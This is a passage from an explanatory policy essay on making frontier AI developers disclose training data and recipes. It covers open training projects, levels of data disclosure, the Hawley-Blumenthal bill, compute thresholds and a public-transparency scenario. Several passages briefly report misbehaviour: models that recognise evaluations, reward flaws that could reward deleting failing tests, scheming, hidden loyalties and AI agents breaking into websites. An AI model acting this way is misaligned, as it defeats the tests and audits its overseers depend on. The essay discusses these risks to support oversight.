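# Requiring frontier AI developers to disclose training data and training recipes to non-profit or public overseers

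## What would be disclosed, and to whom

The few companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, publish little about how they do it. Some lawmakers and researchers want governments to make them disclose their training data and methods to a body that does not profit from AI, as a bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would. Others want the material made public, and some think developers should not have to disclose it at all.

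Training data is everything a model learns from, including text, images, people's ratings of its answers, examples written by other models, and practice tasks. The training recipe is the full account of how the developer turned that data into a model. It covers the selection and mixture of the data, the code, the architecture, the settings, the order of the stages, and the rules for rewarding good answers. The overseer is the government agency or non-profit body that would receive and examine the disclosure. The disclosure is confidential if the overseer may not publish it. Such disclosure goes well beyond black-box access, which lets an outside tester send a model inputs and read its outputs but not see its data, training, or inner workings.

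### How developers make a model

Frontier developers keep the details of their training private, so the best public record comes from a few projects that train large models openly. These include Marin, which Open Athena runs in the United States, and Apertus, from two Swiss technical universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre.

Developers start by collecting and filtering text. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the Marin team did this for a recent large run. The team began with 152 existing datasets containing 18.7 billion documents, or about 25 trillion tokens (the words and pieces of words that language models process). It removed 2.33 billion documents as duplicates, then removed any that shared an exact run of 13 words with a benchmark test, because having seen the answers would inflate a model's score. Software sorted the remaining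 text into 200 buckets, one for each combination of 40 topics and five quality grades. To decide how much to draw from each bucket, the team trained just over a thousand small models on different blends and fitted a formula that predicts test scores from the blend.

At this stage, a recipe contains the list of sources with their versions and licences, the filters, the rules for spotting duplicates, and the proportion of each source. The proportions matter because two developers could start from the same 152 datasets and produce quite different models if one trained on the medical texts once and the other ten times.

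In pre-training, the model goes through this mixture and learns to predict each next token. After every batch of text, an algorithm called the optimiser slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, so that the correct token becomes more probable. Marin's largest model has 535 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them for any one token. It finished pre-training on 5 November 2026, after 18 trillion tokens, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026).

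Dial's account shows how detailed this part of a recipe is. It covers the number and width of the layers, how the model routes each token to 8 of 384 specialised sub-networks, the optimiser for each component, and a formula that sets the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) from the amount of data and the width of the model. Some of these settings leave little room for error. In trials on a much smaller model, the largest spikes in one component's training signal were about 6 times the median. Raising that component's learning rate by a fifth took them to about 60 times the median, and by two fifths to about 700 times. The team also changed the plan during the full run, updating the data mixture and lengthening the passages the model reads from about 4,000 tokens to about 65,000. A pre-training recipe has to include such changes and their timing, along with the code.

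After pre-training, a model can continue a text but is not very good at answering questions or following instructions. Post-training, which follows, shapes its behaviour and skills. Developers usually start by fine-tuning the model on example conversations written by people or other models. They may then train it on pairs of answers labelled to show which is better. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This can change a model a great deal. When the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US non-profit laboratory, applied reinforcement learning directly to one of its small pre-trained models, the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 37.4% to 77.3%, as the Japanese news site oaoage reported in *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026). Someone who had seen only the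 model's pre-training data would have had little reason to expect the higher score.

The recipe for post-training contains the example conversations and a record of who or what wrote them, the ratings and the instructions given to the raters, the practice tasks, the software in which the model works on them, and the scoring rules. It also contains a record of how the released model was derived from earlier ones. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer 2026) describes how the Marin team made Snowball, a model with 67 billion weights. The team produced more than 100 post-trained versions. The one it released has a lineage of 14 models joined by 15 links, some of which are mergers that combined the weights of separate models. Lawmakers who required disclosure of "the recipe" would have to specify whether it includes the discarded versions. Those may be the most informative part, since they record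 what the developer saw and decided against.

Feuer also points out that very little high-quality data for reinforcement learning is public, and that some newer laboratories buy closed datasets from brokers. If a frontier developer does the same, it would have to disclose data it bought from another company, quite possibly under a contract that forbids sharing it.

### What complete disclosure looks like

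Apertus 1.5, from October 2026, comes about as close to complete disclosure as any large model. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe two versions, with 8 and 70 billion weights. Both continue from Apertus 1.0, which had learned from 15 trillion tokens of text. The smaller version trained on roughly 4 trillion more tokens of text, images and audio, and the larger on roughly 2 trillion.

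For every stage Xu and colleagues give the mixture by named dataset. During the first two stages, one collection of web pages chosen for their educational value supplied 47.5% of the text-only tokens. In the third stage its share fell to 20.5%, while code went from about 7% to 21% and mathematics from about 8% to 20%. They give the learning rates too, and the reason they doubled the one for the larger model: trials suggested that the earlier value had been too low. Alongside the report they released:

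- the weights, with major intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training) and a separate checkpoint for each stage of post-training;
- the code for preparing data, training and testing;
- a list of all the training datasets with versions and licences, every one of them open for download;
- the example conversations and the pairs of ranked answers from post-training;
- the charter, a statement of the principles that the team used to guide the model's behaviour.

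Text training data is fairly compact to store. In the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, an older corpus of 3 trillion tokens called Dolma takes up about 10.6 terabytes (9.61 tebibytes). At that rate, the 15 trillion tokens behind Apertus 1.0 would need a little over 50 terabytes, which would easily fit on a few dozen ordinary hard drives. Images take up much more space. Xu and colleagues report that the raw copy of a single source, a public collection of web documents with their pictures, occupied about 700 terabytes before they compressed and filtered it. That is some 5,000 times the size of the finished 70-billion-weight model, which takes up 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight.

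Even projects this open do not always provide a copy of the data. The Marin team publishes the code that fetches each dataset from its original source, but not the dataset itself, so that creators keep control of their work. Held accepts that when a creator withdraws something, nobody can reconstruct the exact training data. One of Marin's sources, a collection of computer code, shrinks a little with each round of opt-out requests. An overseer investigating a model two years after its release would need a copy of the data as it was at training, which most open projects do not now offer the public.

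The newest release of this kind, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* of 30 November 2026, covers only five small models, of at most 2.7 billion weights each, but it goes further than earlier releases in disclosing checkpoints. Ai2 published 1,707 checkpoints, according to oaoage, and the *Olmicro* collection includes the full training state, so a researcher can restart training from a saved point.

Such releases are rare. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from open-source ones, which come with training data and code. Most well-known "open" models are open-weight. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe needed to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. DR Tulu, an AI agent for web research, came with its weights, data and training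 code, but *Project Greenhouse* (2026) does not count it as fully open because its developers built it on another model whose pre-training data and recipe are not fully available. A disclosure law would have the same problem with any developer that builds on someone else's model.

None of the fully open models is at the frontier. Feuer puts Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. The fully open models show that complete disclosure is technically feasible for a large model, but they are weaker evidence of how much it would harm a company with competitors.

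### Levels of disclosure for data

A developer can be called "transparent" whether it discloses a little or a lot. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts disclosures about data into five levels, according to what the recipient receives.

| Level | What the recipient gets | A question it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | A description of the data: size, kinds of source, filtering, whether it includes personal or copyrighted material | Does the developer train on personal information at all? |
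| 1b. Supply chain | An account of how, when and from whom the data came: licences, vendors, consent, the pay of the people who labelled it | Does the developer report a licence for its news archive? |
| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no for each document the recipient submits | Is this novel in the data? |
| 2b. Subset access | Samples, some of the component datasets, or the prompts that generated them | What do the practice conversations look like? |
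| 2c. Full access | The entire dataset for one or more parts of training | Is there anything in the data that nobody thought to ask about? |

Their main complaint about existing policy is the specification gap, their term for the distance between the goal a law announces and the disclosure that would serve it. On copyright, for example, California's training data law asks developers to state whether their datasets include any protected material, which is level 1a disclosure. But copyright attaches to a work from the moment someone creates it, so for a dataset drawn from the open web the answer is nearly always yes, which doesn't tell a novelist whether the dataset includes her novel. She needs level 2a disclosure to find that out, while a regulator checking whether the developer obtained licences needs the supply-chain records of level 1b.

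An accurate description can also omit the decision that matters. The Apertus team honours website owners' opt-outs from data collection. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of doing this for the team's largest collection of web pages with pictures. Keeping only images from sites whose opt-out status appears in a known database would have discarded about 96% of the collection, while dropping only the sites known to have opted out removed about 2%. A developer using either rule could describe it in the same words, as honouring opt-outs.

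The disclosure needed about personal data also depends on who is asking. A consumer who prefers products trained without personal information needs only a truthful statement at level 1a. A person who wants to know whether her own name and likeness went into a particular model needs membership access, which Shen and colleagues say no current policy requires. Questioning the model is a poor substitute, since it may never repeat a passage it learned from.

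Other aims require still more access. Auditors judging whether a dataset represents a population fairly need a large random sample or the full dataset. So does anyone who has to verify what a developer discloses at a lower level, because, as Shen and colleagues note, checking a developer's yes-or-no answers requires access to the underlying data. The novelist can manage with 2a, but unless someone with 2c access checks the answers for her, she has to take the developer's word.

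Supporters of an overseer care most about dangerous material, which the lower levels of disclosure are poorly suited to finding. An overseer worried about, say, instructions for making a pathogen more transmissible does not have a list of documents to submit for a yes or no answer. A random sample is also likely to miss rare documents. If 1,000 such documents were among the 18.7 billion that Marin started with, a random sample of a million would have roughly a 5% chance of containing at least one. To find rare items, an overseer has to search the full dataset by meaning, because a search for exact wording misses paraphrases and translations.

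### From data to recipes

Disclosing the training data alone, at any level, leaves questions open. Shen and colleagues observe that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because a developer can give some examples extra weight during training, and no transparency requirement covers its choices in designing the algorithm. In the Apertus recipe, the team leaves out a random selection of tokens from the text the model must predict during training, which makes it much harder for the model to reproduce any passage word for word. Two models trained with and without this technique would raise rather different copyright problems for a publisher, even if the lists of books they were trained on were identical.

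Shen and colleagues' levels apply to data, but they can be extended to recipes fairly easily. The lowest level is a written description from which an overseer can learn which training stages exist, for instance that the developer fine-tuned the model on conversations and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks. A full specification adds the settings, the proportions of the mixture and the scoring rules, in enough detail for an expert to spot something odd, such as a rule that rewards a model for finishing a task by any means. The next level is runnable code. Because code is what the computers executed, it gives the developer less room to make its training sound better than it was, though an overseer would still have to establish that it had received the right version.

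The top level of disclosure is the logs and checkpoints of the actual run, which show where it departed from the developer's specification. The Marin team published the architecture, data and predicted results for its 535-billion-weight model and let anyone follow the run live, so outsiders could compare the forecast with the outcome week by week (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). An overseer with similar records from a frontier developer could see when a new batch of data was added and test the checkpoints from before and after.

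Even with runnable code, an overseer usually could not repeat the whole training run. Dial reports that the Marin run had 768 Nvidia GB200 chips and a schedule of about 80 days, and Marin has only ten full-time staff. An overseer might be able to repeat short stretches from a saved checkpoint, or train small models on parts of the data. Resuming from a checkpoint requires the training state as well as the weights, so a rule that asked for "checkpoints" without saying which kind could leave the overseer without what it needs.

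Information at the upper end of this scale is also the most commercially valuable. Much of a frontier recipe is likely to qualify as a trade secret, which is information the law protects because its secrecy makes it valuable. Who receives the information, and in what form, therefore matters about as much as how much is disclosed.

### Recipients and forms

Developers could disclose this information to a government agency, a non-profit body or the public. An agency can have legal powers to demand documents and penalise false ones, and the law can bind its staff to secrecy. A non-profit body, such as a research institute or an independent testing organisation, might have more relevant expertise and more distance from politics, but developers would not have to cooperate without a statute or contract requiring it. Public disclosure would in practice reach journalists, academics, rights holders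 and competitors, since few other people will read a training log. It also cannot be undone, whereas a careless overseer can at least lose its access.

Different recipients could receive different information. The disclosure laws in force in the European Union and California require developers to publish a summary that describes the training data without including it. A government could keep that public summary and also require developers to disclose more to an overseer in confidence. In the EU, the natural recipient would be the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models.

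A deposit is one of three forms in which the material can reach an overseer. The developer delivers a copy, and the overseer stores it and can search it at any time without telling the developer what it is looking for. A deposit also preserves the material as it was on a given date, even if the original sources later shrink or disappear. The drawbacks are that a second copy of very valuable files is kept at another site, and that this copy is very large if the model was trained on images.

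In an on-site inspection, the data stays on the developer's computers and the overseer's staff examine it there. Courts already use this arrangement. Shen and colleagues cite a US district court that allowed data owners to inspect a developer's training data for unauthorised use of their work. How much inspectors can find depends largely on which tools they may bring and how long they may stay. An inspector with only a search box will find exact copies and little else.

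Answers on request expose the least, because the developer shares only its replies to the overseer's questions. For data, this is close to membership access and has the same weakness. The overseer learns only what it thought to ask and depends on the developer to answer truthfully.

A law could also combine these forms of disclosure. Developers could deposit code, settings and scoring rules with the overseer, since these take up little space and the overseer will want to read them slowly and more than once. Hundreds of terabytes of web pages and pictures could stay with the developer, provided it has to keep them unchanged and let inspectors run their own searches.

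## The case for disclosure to an overseer in confidence

Supporters of confidential disclosure argue that developers know things about their models that nobody else can see, and that they profit when that information is interpreted favourably. They also argue that tests of a model's outputs may miss things it learned in training, and that an overseer with no commercial stake can examine the training without giving the developer's secrets to its rivals. Someone who accepts all four premises has good reason to want more than developers' own reports and black-box tests.

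### What only developers can see

Developers concede that outsiders know little. Anthropic introduces its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* by stating that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". OpenAI declined to explain how it built the dataset for GPT-4, citing competition and safety, according to the UK's Open Data Institute.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the pre-training loss of the company's models since 2023 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gave some idea of how much outsiders had been unable to see. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and laboratories rarely publish it. The figures include three models that Anthropic has not released, the newest of which its staff already use. That model scores 186.3 on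 the company's internal capability index, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic sells, scores 179.4.

Governments write AI rules with much less information than such disclosure would provide. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that early drafts of the EU AI Act did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

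### Who interprets the evidence

A developer decides which tests to run, when to stop testing and what to publish, and it earns nothing from a model it holds back. Evidence about a model's risks is often ambiguous, and a company under commercial pressure can settle in good faith on the interpretation that favors release.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that even a cooperative developer may withhold important evidence from the public. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR extensive access but kept the right to redact any non-public information. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them, on the grounds that it could help other developers move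 faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Nothing here suggests that Anthropic was hiding bad news, and its reason for the redactions is plausible. But readers have to take the conclusions on trust, and METR saw the evidence only because Anthropic agreed to show it. Supporters of mandatory disclosure want an overseer that can read such material without the developer's permission. Because the overseer would not publish the material, worry about competitors would not justify withholding it.

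Developers sometimes disclose information or agree to outside scrutiny despite the conflict of interest. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that publishing facts about the company's training puts it at a competitive disadvantage, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported, but Anthropic published them anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

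Critics reply that a company can withdraw what it volunteers. In September 2026 a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories welcomed the voluntary commitments but objected that they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked Congress for mandatory, independent audits and for safety standards set by government, but not for access to training data. An auditor with only black-box access could do much of what they asked. The conflict of interest justifies an independent examiner, but showing that the examiner needs the training recipe requires a further argument.

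### What tests can miss

A tester can try only a tiny share of the inputs that a model will meet in use, and the model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Kaplan gives figures from an automated audit for misaligned behaviour that Anthropic ran on four recent models, where lower scores are better. Fable 5.2 did best, at 2.67, while Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, scored 3.19. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being evaluated, so Kaplan treats the result as preliminary. An overseer who saw only the audit scores couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real.

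Training records are a different kind of evidence because they show what the developer rewarded. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the software in which a model attempts practice tasks. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that intense training can amplify a scoring flaw in even one of them, and he connects some recently reported incidents with faulty environments. Someone who reads the scoring code might notice that it rewards deleting a failing test, for example, before anyone sees the model do this in use, but they might also miss it among thousands of environments. Only experiments can show how often auditors with this access find problems that testers overlook.

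An overseer who saw only the pre-training data could misjudge what a frontier model can do, as with Ai2's small model. By Kaplan's figures, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same pre-training loss, 0.279, but they score 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a better loss than its o3 model but a lower score, 137 against 149. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference.

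### Looking without publishing

A government agency doesn't sell models, so in principle a developer can show it a trade secret without losing anything. Regulators in other industries already get this kind of access. Kolt and colleagues cite aviation authorities, which inspect new aircraft technology, and financial regulators, which get privileged access to new products. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, add the US programme for dangerous pathogens, which requires laboratories to report which agents they handle, who has access to them and how they secure them, and sends inspectors to check the answers.

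A good overseer needs more than commercial independence. Kolt and colleagues list four qualities that a government recipient needs: security to protect what it receives, technical competence to understand it, legal authority and resources to act on it, and independence to act impartially. They say governments have yet to develop this combination. An agency with no stake in AI but poor computer security could leave everyone worse off, because it would hold several developers' secrets in one place.

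### Earlier proposals

The idea is a few years old, and its early versions involved less disclosure than the current one. President Biden's executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report on their training activities and on the results of safety tests for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, went further on data in *Safe before Sale*, which called on regulators to make developers document and disclose their pre-training and fine-tuning datasets, as ODI recounts. A private member's bill in the House of Lords would have required AI providers to tell a new "AI Authority" about their training data, but it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in May 2024.

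Kolt and colleagues, three of whom worked on the paper while at the developer Google DeepMind, proposed dividing the information by recipient. Only government would receive details of current and upcoming training runs, including the architecture, data filtering, human feedback and reward functions. Government, independent experts and other participating developers would all see test results, incidents and safeguards. Kolt and colleagues admit that the two kinds of information are hard to separate. For example, a new method for making a model follow instructions is a safety measure that other developers ought to know about, but also a commercial advantage.

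McKernon and colleagues wanted national registries with confidential entries on each frontier model. Developers would register a model before deployment and give the amount, type and provenance of its training data, but not the data itself. They would review the entry twice a year and face fines set as a percentage of turnover for failing to comply. Businesses would have to check that any frontier model they used was registered. McKernon and colleagues deliberately kept the demands small, asking mostly for information that developers already had, and rejected licensing.

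None of these proposals would give a non-profit the full recipe. Kolt and colleagues come closest, since they would share information on risks with civil-society experts, but they would share the training details only with government. McKernon and colleagues want governments to run the registry with as little outsourcing as possible. Non-profits have so far gained more access by developers' invitation, as METR did at Anthropic.

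### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The fullest legal draft is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which US Senators Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced on 29 September 2025. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI systems.

Section 4 contains the duty to disclose. Every covered developer must take part in the programme. It must also provide, when the Secretary of Energy asks, the materials that the programme needs, which may include:

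- the system's underlying code;
- the data used to train it;
- its weights or other adjustable parameters;
- the "interface engine" or other implementation of the system;
- detailed information about its training, architecture or other aspects.

This covers the weights and nearly everything in a recipe. A registry entry of the kind McKernon and colleagues proposed would describe the training data, whereas the Secretary could demand all of the data. The last item is broad enough to include reward rules, training logs and discarded versions, although the bill doesn't mention them.

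Developers must disclose material only when the department requests it, so a developer might hand over very little if the department did not know what to ask for. The bill does not specify whether the developer must deliver copies or may keep the material on its own computers for inspection. It also sets no deadline for the department to make its request or finish its review.

Nobody may deploy an advanced system without complying with this duty, and deployment includes selling the system, giving outsiders access to it and releasing it openly. Anyone who breaches the duty or the ban on deployment faces a fine of at least $1,000,000 a day, or at least $365 million for a violation that lasts a year. The department must give the developer a formal report on the risks and send Congress its conclusions, but the bill gives it no power to stop a developer that complies from releasing its model,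 whatever the tests show.

The draft contains surprisingly little about secrecy, given that the scheme's supporters rely on it. The programme would offer classified testing and, where feasible, classified assessments by independent third parties. But the draft has no clause on trade secrets, on which officials may see the material or on how long the department may keep it. Developers would have to rely on general federal law on these points.

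The bill would require the Secretary to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress within 360 days, and to update the plan every year. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, including nationalisation. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill provides no money for this work.

### What its supporters say

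The sponsors' stated reasons are broader than AI safety. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by his office, Josh Hawley argues that Congress must not let national security, civil liberties and protections for workers "take a back seat to AI". Blumenthal accuses companies of rushing unsafe products to market without proper testing, and wants a federal body to look for threats to infrastructure, jobs and liberties. Both say the programme would leave the public better informed. These are good reasons for independent testing. Neither senator explains there why the department should also have the training data, so that part of the bill rests on the argument that tests can miss what training put into a model.

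A more detailed defence comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), which gives its author's personal views, praises the bill for requiring disclosure before deployment. The author argues that this would give the government an understanding it now lacks of the most advanced systems. The author also supports the bill's focus on loss of control, weapons and scheming (a model deceiving the people who run it), and hopes that a working programme would build technical capacity in government and strengthen US credibility in international negotiations.

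The author names two weaknesses in the bill. It has no international provisions, although a dangerous system built abroad would threaten Americans too, and it does not require disclosure before training begins or before a developer uses a model internally. Kaplan's figures have since made the second weakness more serious. By August 2026 Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, its best released model. Under the bill, internal use of such a model would not count as deployment, however much research it did for the company. The scheme Kolt and colleagues proposed in 2024 would have covered upcoming training runs.

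The text may apply a little more broadly than MIRI's author says. Its definition of a covered developer includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run for an advanced system, so the Secretary could try to request material before release. A developer could respond that a system counts as advanced only if it "was trained" with enough computing power, so an unfinished system doesn't qualify. The drafters could add a sentence specifying whether unfinished systems count.

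### Which models the bill would cover

The bill applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight per token. Marin's largest model has 23 billion active weights for each token and was pre-trained on 18 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took an estimated 2.5 × 10^24 operations, about a fortieth of the threshold.

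Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that many used considerably fewer. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan attributes the low totals to improvements in algorithms. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it put no limit on the pace of its research.

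If S. 2938 had been in force in 2026, then, it would not have covered most new Claude models, though the exceptions may be the ones that matter most. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same LessWrong discussion, reads Anthropic's statement as consistent with its strongest lines, Mythos and Fable, being above the threshold, and probably Opus 5.5 too. That is an outsider's guess, and it would become less reassuring with each generation if Kaplan is right about algorithms.

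The total also depends on what counts as training. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training took 90 to 99% of a model's training computation when the EU drafted its AI Act, and was a fair guide to the model's abilities. Developers now also use a lot of computation to generate artificial training data and for distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. The rules often exclude this computation, and it is unclear whether S. 2938 counts it. A small model trained on the answers of a very large one could therefore gain many of the larger model's abilities and stay well under the limit.

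Developers usually keep their training computation secret, and outsiders' estimates vary widely. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, criticised a proposed lower threshold as far below the leading models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts those models at roughly 10^27 operations. Kaplan published his much lower figures four days later. The bill does not separately require developers to report a model's training computation, so in practice each developer would be the first to judge whether the law applied to it. This is odd because the bill's supporters distrust companies' judgments of their own models.

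The drafters expected the threshold to become outdated, so they let the Secretary write a rule with a new definition of an advanced system, which need not be based on computing power. But the Secretary must submit the rule to Congress, and it takes effect only if both chambers pass a joint resolution approving it and the president signs the resolution or Congress overrides a veto. This is about as hard as amending the statute, so in effect the Secretary can only propose a new definition. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had advised regulators to update such thresholds as the technology changed and to combine them with other measures. An agency that needs a new law for each update would struggle to keep the definition current.

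Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the bill's. According to IT之家, McCandlish argues that the bill's threshold can miss capable models and that it left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. Sacks objects that the lower threshold would burden smaller companies. Marin's model would still fall below it by a factor of four.

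A threshold based on what models can do would follow the danger more closely. Kaplan proposes tracking capabilities after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and AI's share in developing new AI. But someone would have to test a model before anyone knew whether a disclosure law covered it. Lawmakers could avoid this by covering every large model from any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research, since they can check spending without seeing the model.

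### Where the bill stands

The bill has not moved since the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who sits on that committee and chairs a subcommittee, became another cosponsor in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her influence might be enough to get the bill considered, but opposition from the AI industry could still stop it.

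The sponsors, Hawley and Blumenthal, tried again in September 2026. By then, groups of AI agents had broken into public websites, and current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly warned about their companies' products. The senators wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. House Speaker Mike Johnson indicated that the House would not act before the November elections, and President Trump dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a hoax. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

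Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee presented a competing framework for catastrophic AI risks in October. If S. 2938 does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, which would at least give them a chance to change the threshold.

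## The case for disclosure to everyone

Under confidential disclosure, only the few people the overseer admits can judge the material. Some researchers think that is too few, because nobody yet knows which details of training make a model dangerous. They want developers to publish nearly all their research. A much more modest bill in the US House of Representatives would have developers publish descriptions of their data and tests, but not their methods.

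### The limits of a confidential review

Some of the best evidence for wider disclosure comes from *total research transparency would be nice*, a Planned Obsolescence blog post by a METR employee who ran a confidential review. The review led to METR's Frontier Risk Report, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part. METR had to justify every question in advance by showing how it related to the risk of misaligned models. It could ask whether a model's architecture lets it think in "neuralese" (streams of numbers that people can't read) instead of English, and all four companies said they used no such architecture. But it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the employee compared this to auditing a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether anyone knows of a door that might be unlocked.

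Lawyers and communications staff at the companies reviewed the answers. Because the companies could redact anything they had shared, for months only a small group at METR could see and discuss all of it. When METR could talk to more people about the report, many new considerations came up. In a separate exercise, only one person had that access, and he spent three weeks hiding from his own manager how the exercise was going.

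Legal powers would address some of these problems better than publication would. METR depended on the companies' consent, whereas under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill the Secretary of Energy could demand detailed information about training. But the department would still have few reviewers, and secrecy would keep them from testing their ideas on outside colleagues.

### How total research transparency would work

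The most detailed proposal for publication is in *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. The group, which also produced *AI 2027*, calls the scenario Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to regulate frontier AI jointly, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Both countries also adopt "total research transparency", under which the public can see almost all the algorithms, code, experiments and training runs of every frontier project.

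The plan separates two kinds of datacentre. Inference datacentres run approved models for customers, while research datacentres handle training and experiments. Companies would still own the research datacentres, but would put them on shared campuses where US and Chinese auditors check that each company logs its work. The information would go into three databases:

- The opaque internal database holds the weights, records of the model's internal activity, some datasets and some training settings. Nobody can view it directly, including the company's own researchers.
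- The transparent internal database holds everything else, including code, prompts and the reasoning that AI models write out. Only people inside the security boundary of the research datacentre can consult it directly.
- The public database records everything that enters or leaves, including researchers' commands and outsiders' queries. Anyone can read it.

Outsiders can request information from the transparent internal database, or ask an AI to search it and write a report. The answer then appears in the public database. Outsiders can also buy computing time in the research datacentre and run experiments on partly trained models, with the same access as company researchers.

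Weights and a significant part of the training data stay closed. The project fears that leaked weights would speed up secret AI projects and make misuse easier, so the plan caps the data leaving the research datacentres at about 1 megabyte a second, or roughly 86 gigabytes a day, and auctions the capacity. At two bytes per weight, copying out Marin's 535-billion-weight model would take more than 12 days, even if the transfer used all the capacity.

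Code and documents are small enough to pass through easily, but training data is not. The 15 trillion tokens of text behind Apertus 1.0 would take more than a year and a half to pass through. So even this plan would not give the public what Shen and colleagues call full access to the data. Someone looking for dangerous material would have to send in a search and wait for the result.

### What more readers could catch

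Officials who regulate AI need technical advice, but while the evidence is secret, the main experts who know it work for the companies the officials are trying to regulate. A government could share the evidence in confidence with academics and rival developers, and a rival has good reason to point out a competitor's recklessness. But the government would have to choose the right experts, and the project expects every company to be biased against rules for the whole industry. If the evidence were public, anyone could use it to write a risk analysis, and courts could use it too.

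More people could also check developers' safety claims. A developer may defend a new model with a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to use. One bad assumption can make the argument fail, and under secrecy a fairly small group has to find it. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the project's reply to a critic, says the plan would open evidence now "sealed away in the labs" to academics, independent researchers and the public.

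The project also expects publication to make cheating harder. A company trying to hide a forbidden training run could learn what a small, overworked team of auditors usually checks, but it could hardly predict every analysis that outsiders might run on its logs. Planned Obsolescence adds that the rules would not have to cover every edge case, because informed outsiders could object as soon as a company violated the spirit of a vague principle.

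One worry is secret loyalties, which are hidden aims that a company or government trains into a model. Government auditors might miss one because they are busy, or ignore it because they share the politics behind it. A public record of training would let the auditors' political opponents look for it. It would also let the public judge the overseer. When a company complains that a regulator is punishing it for political reasons, outsiders have no good way to tell whether the complaint is fair if they can't see the evidence.

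This argument assumes that enough competent people, or AI systems working for them, would examine the records. Nobody has tried disclosure to everyone at the frontier. Marin lets anyone follow its training runs, but a project that chose to be open has little reason to hide anything, so it can't show whether strangers would catch a company that was hiding something.

### Whether openness weakens the race

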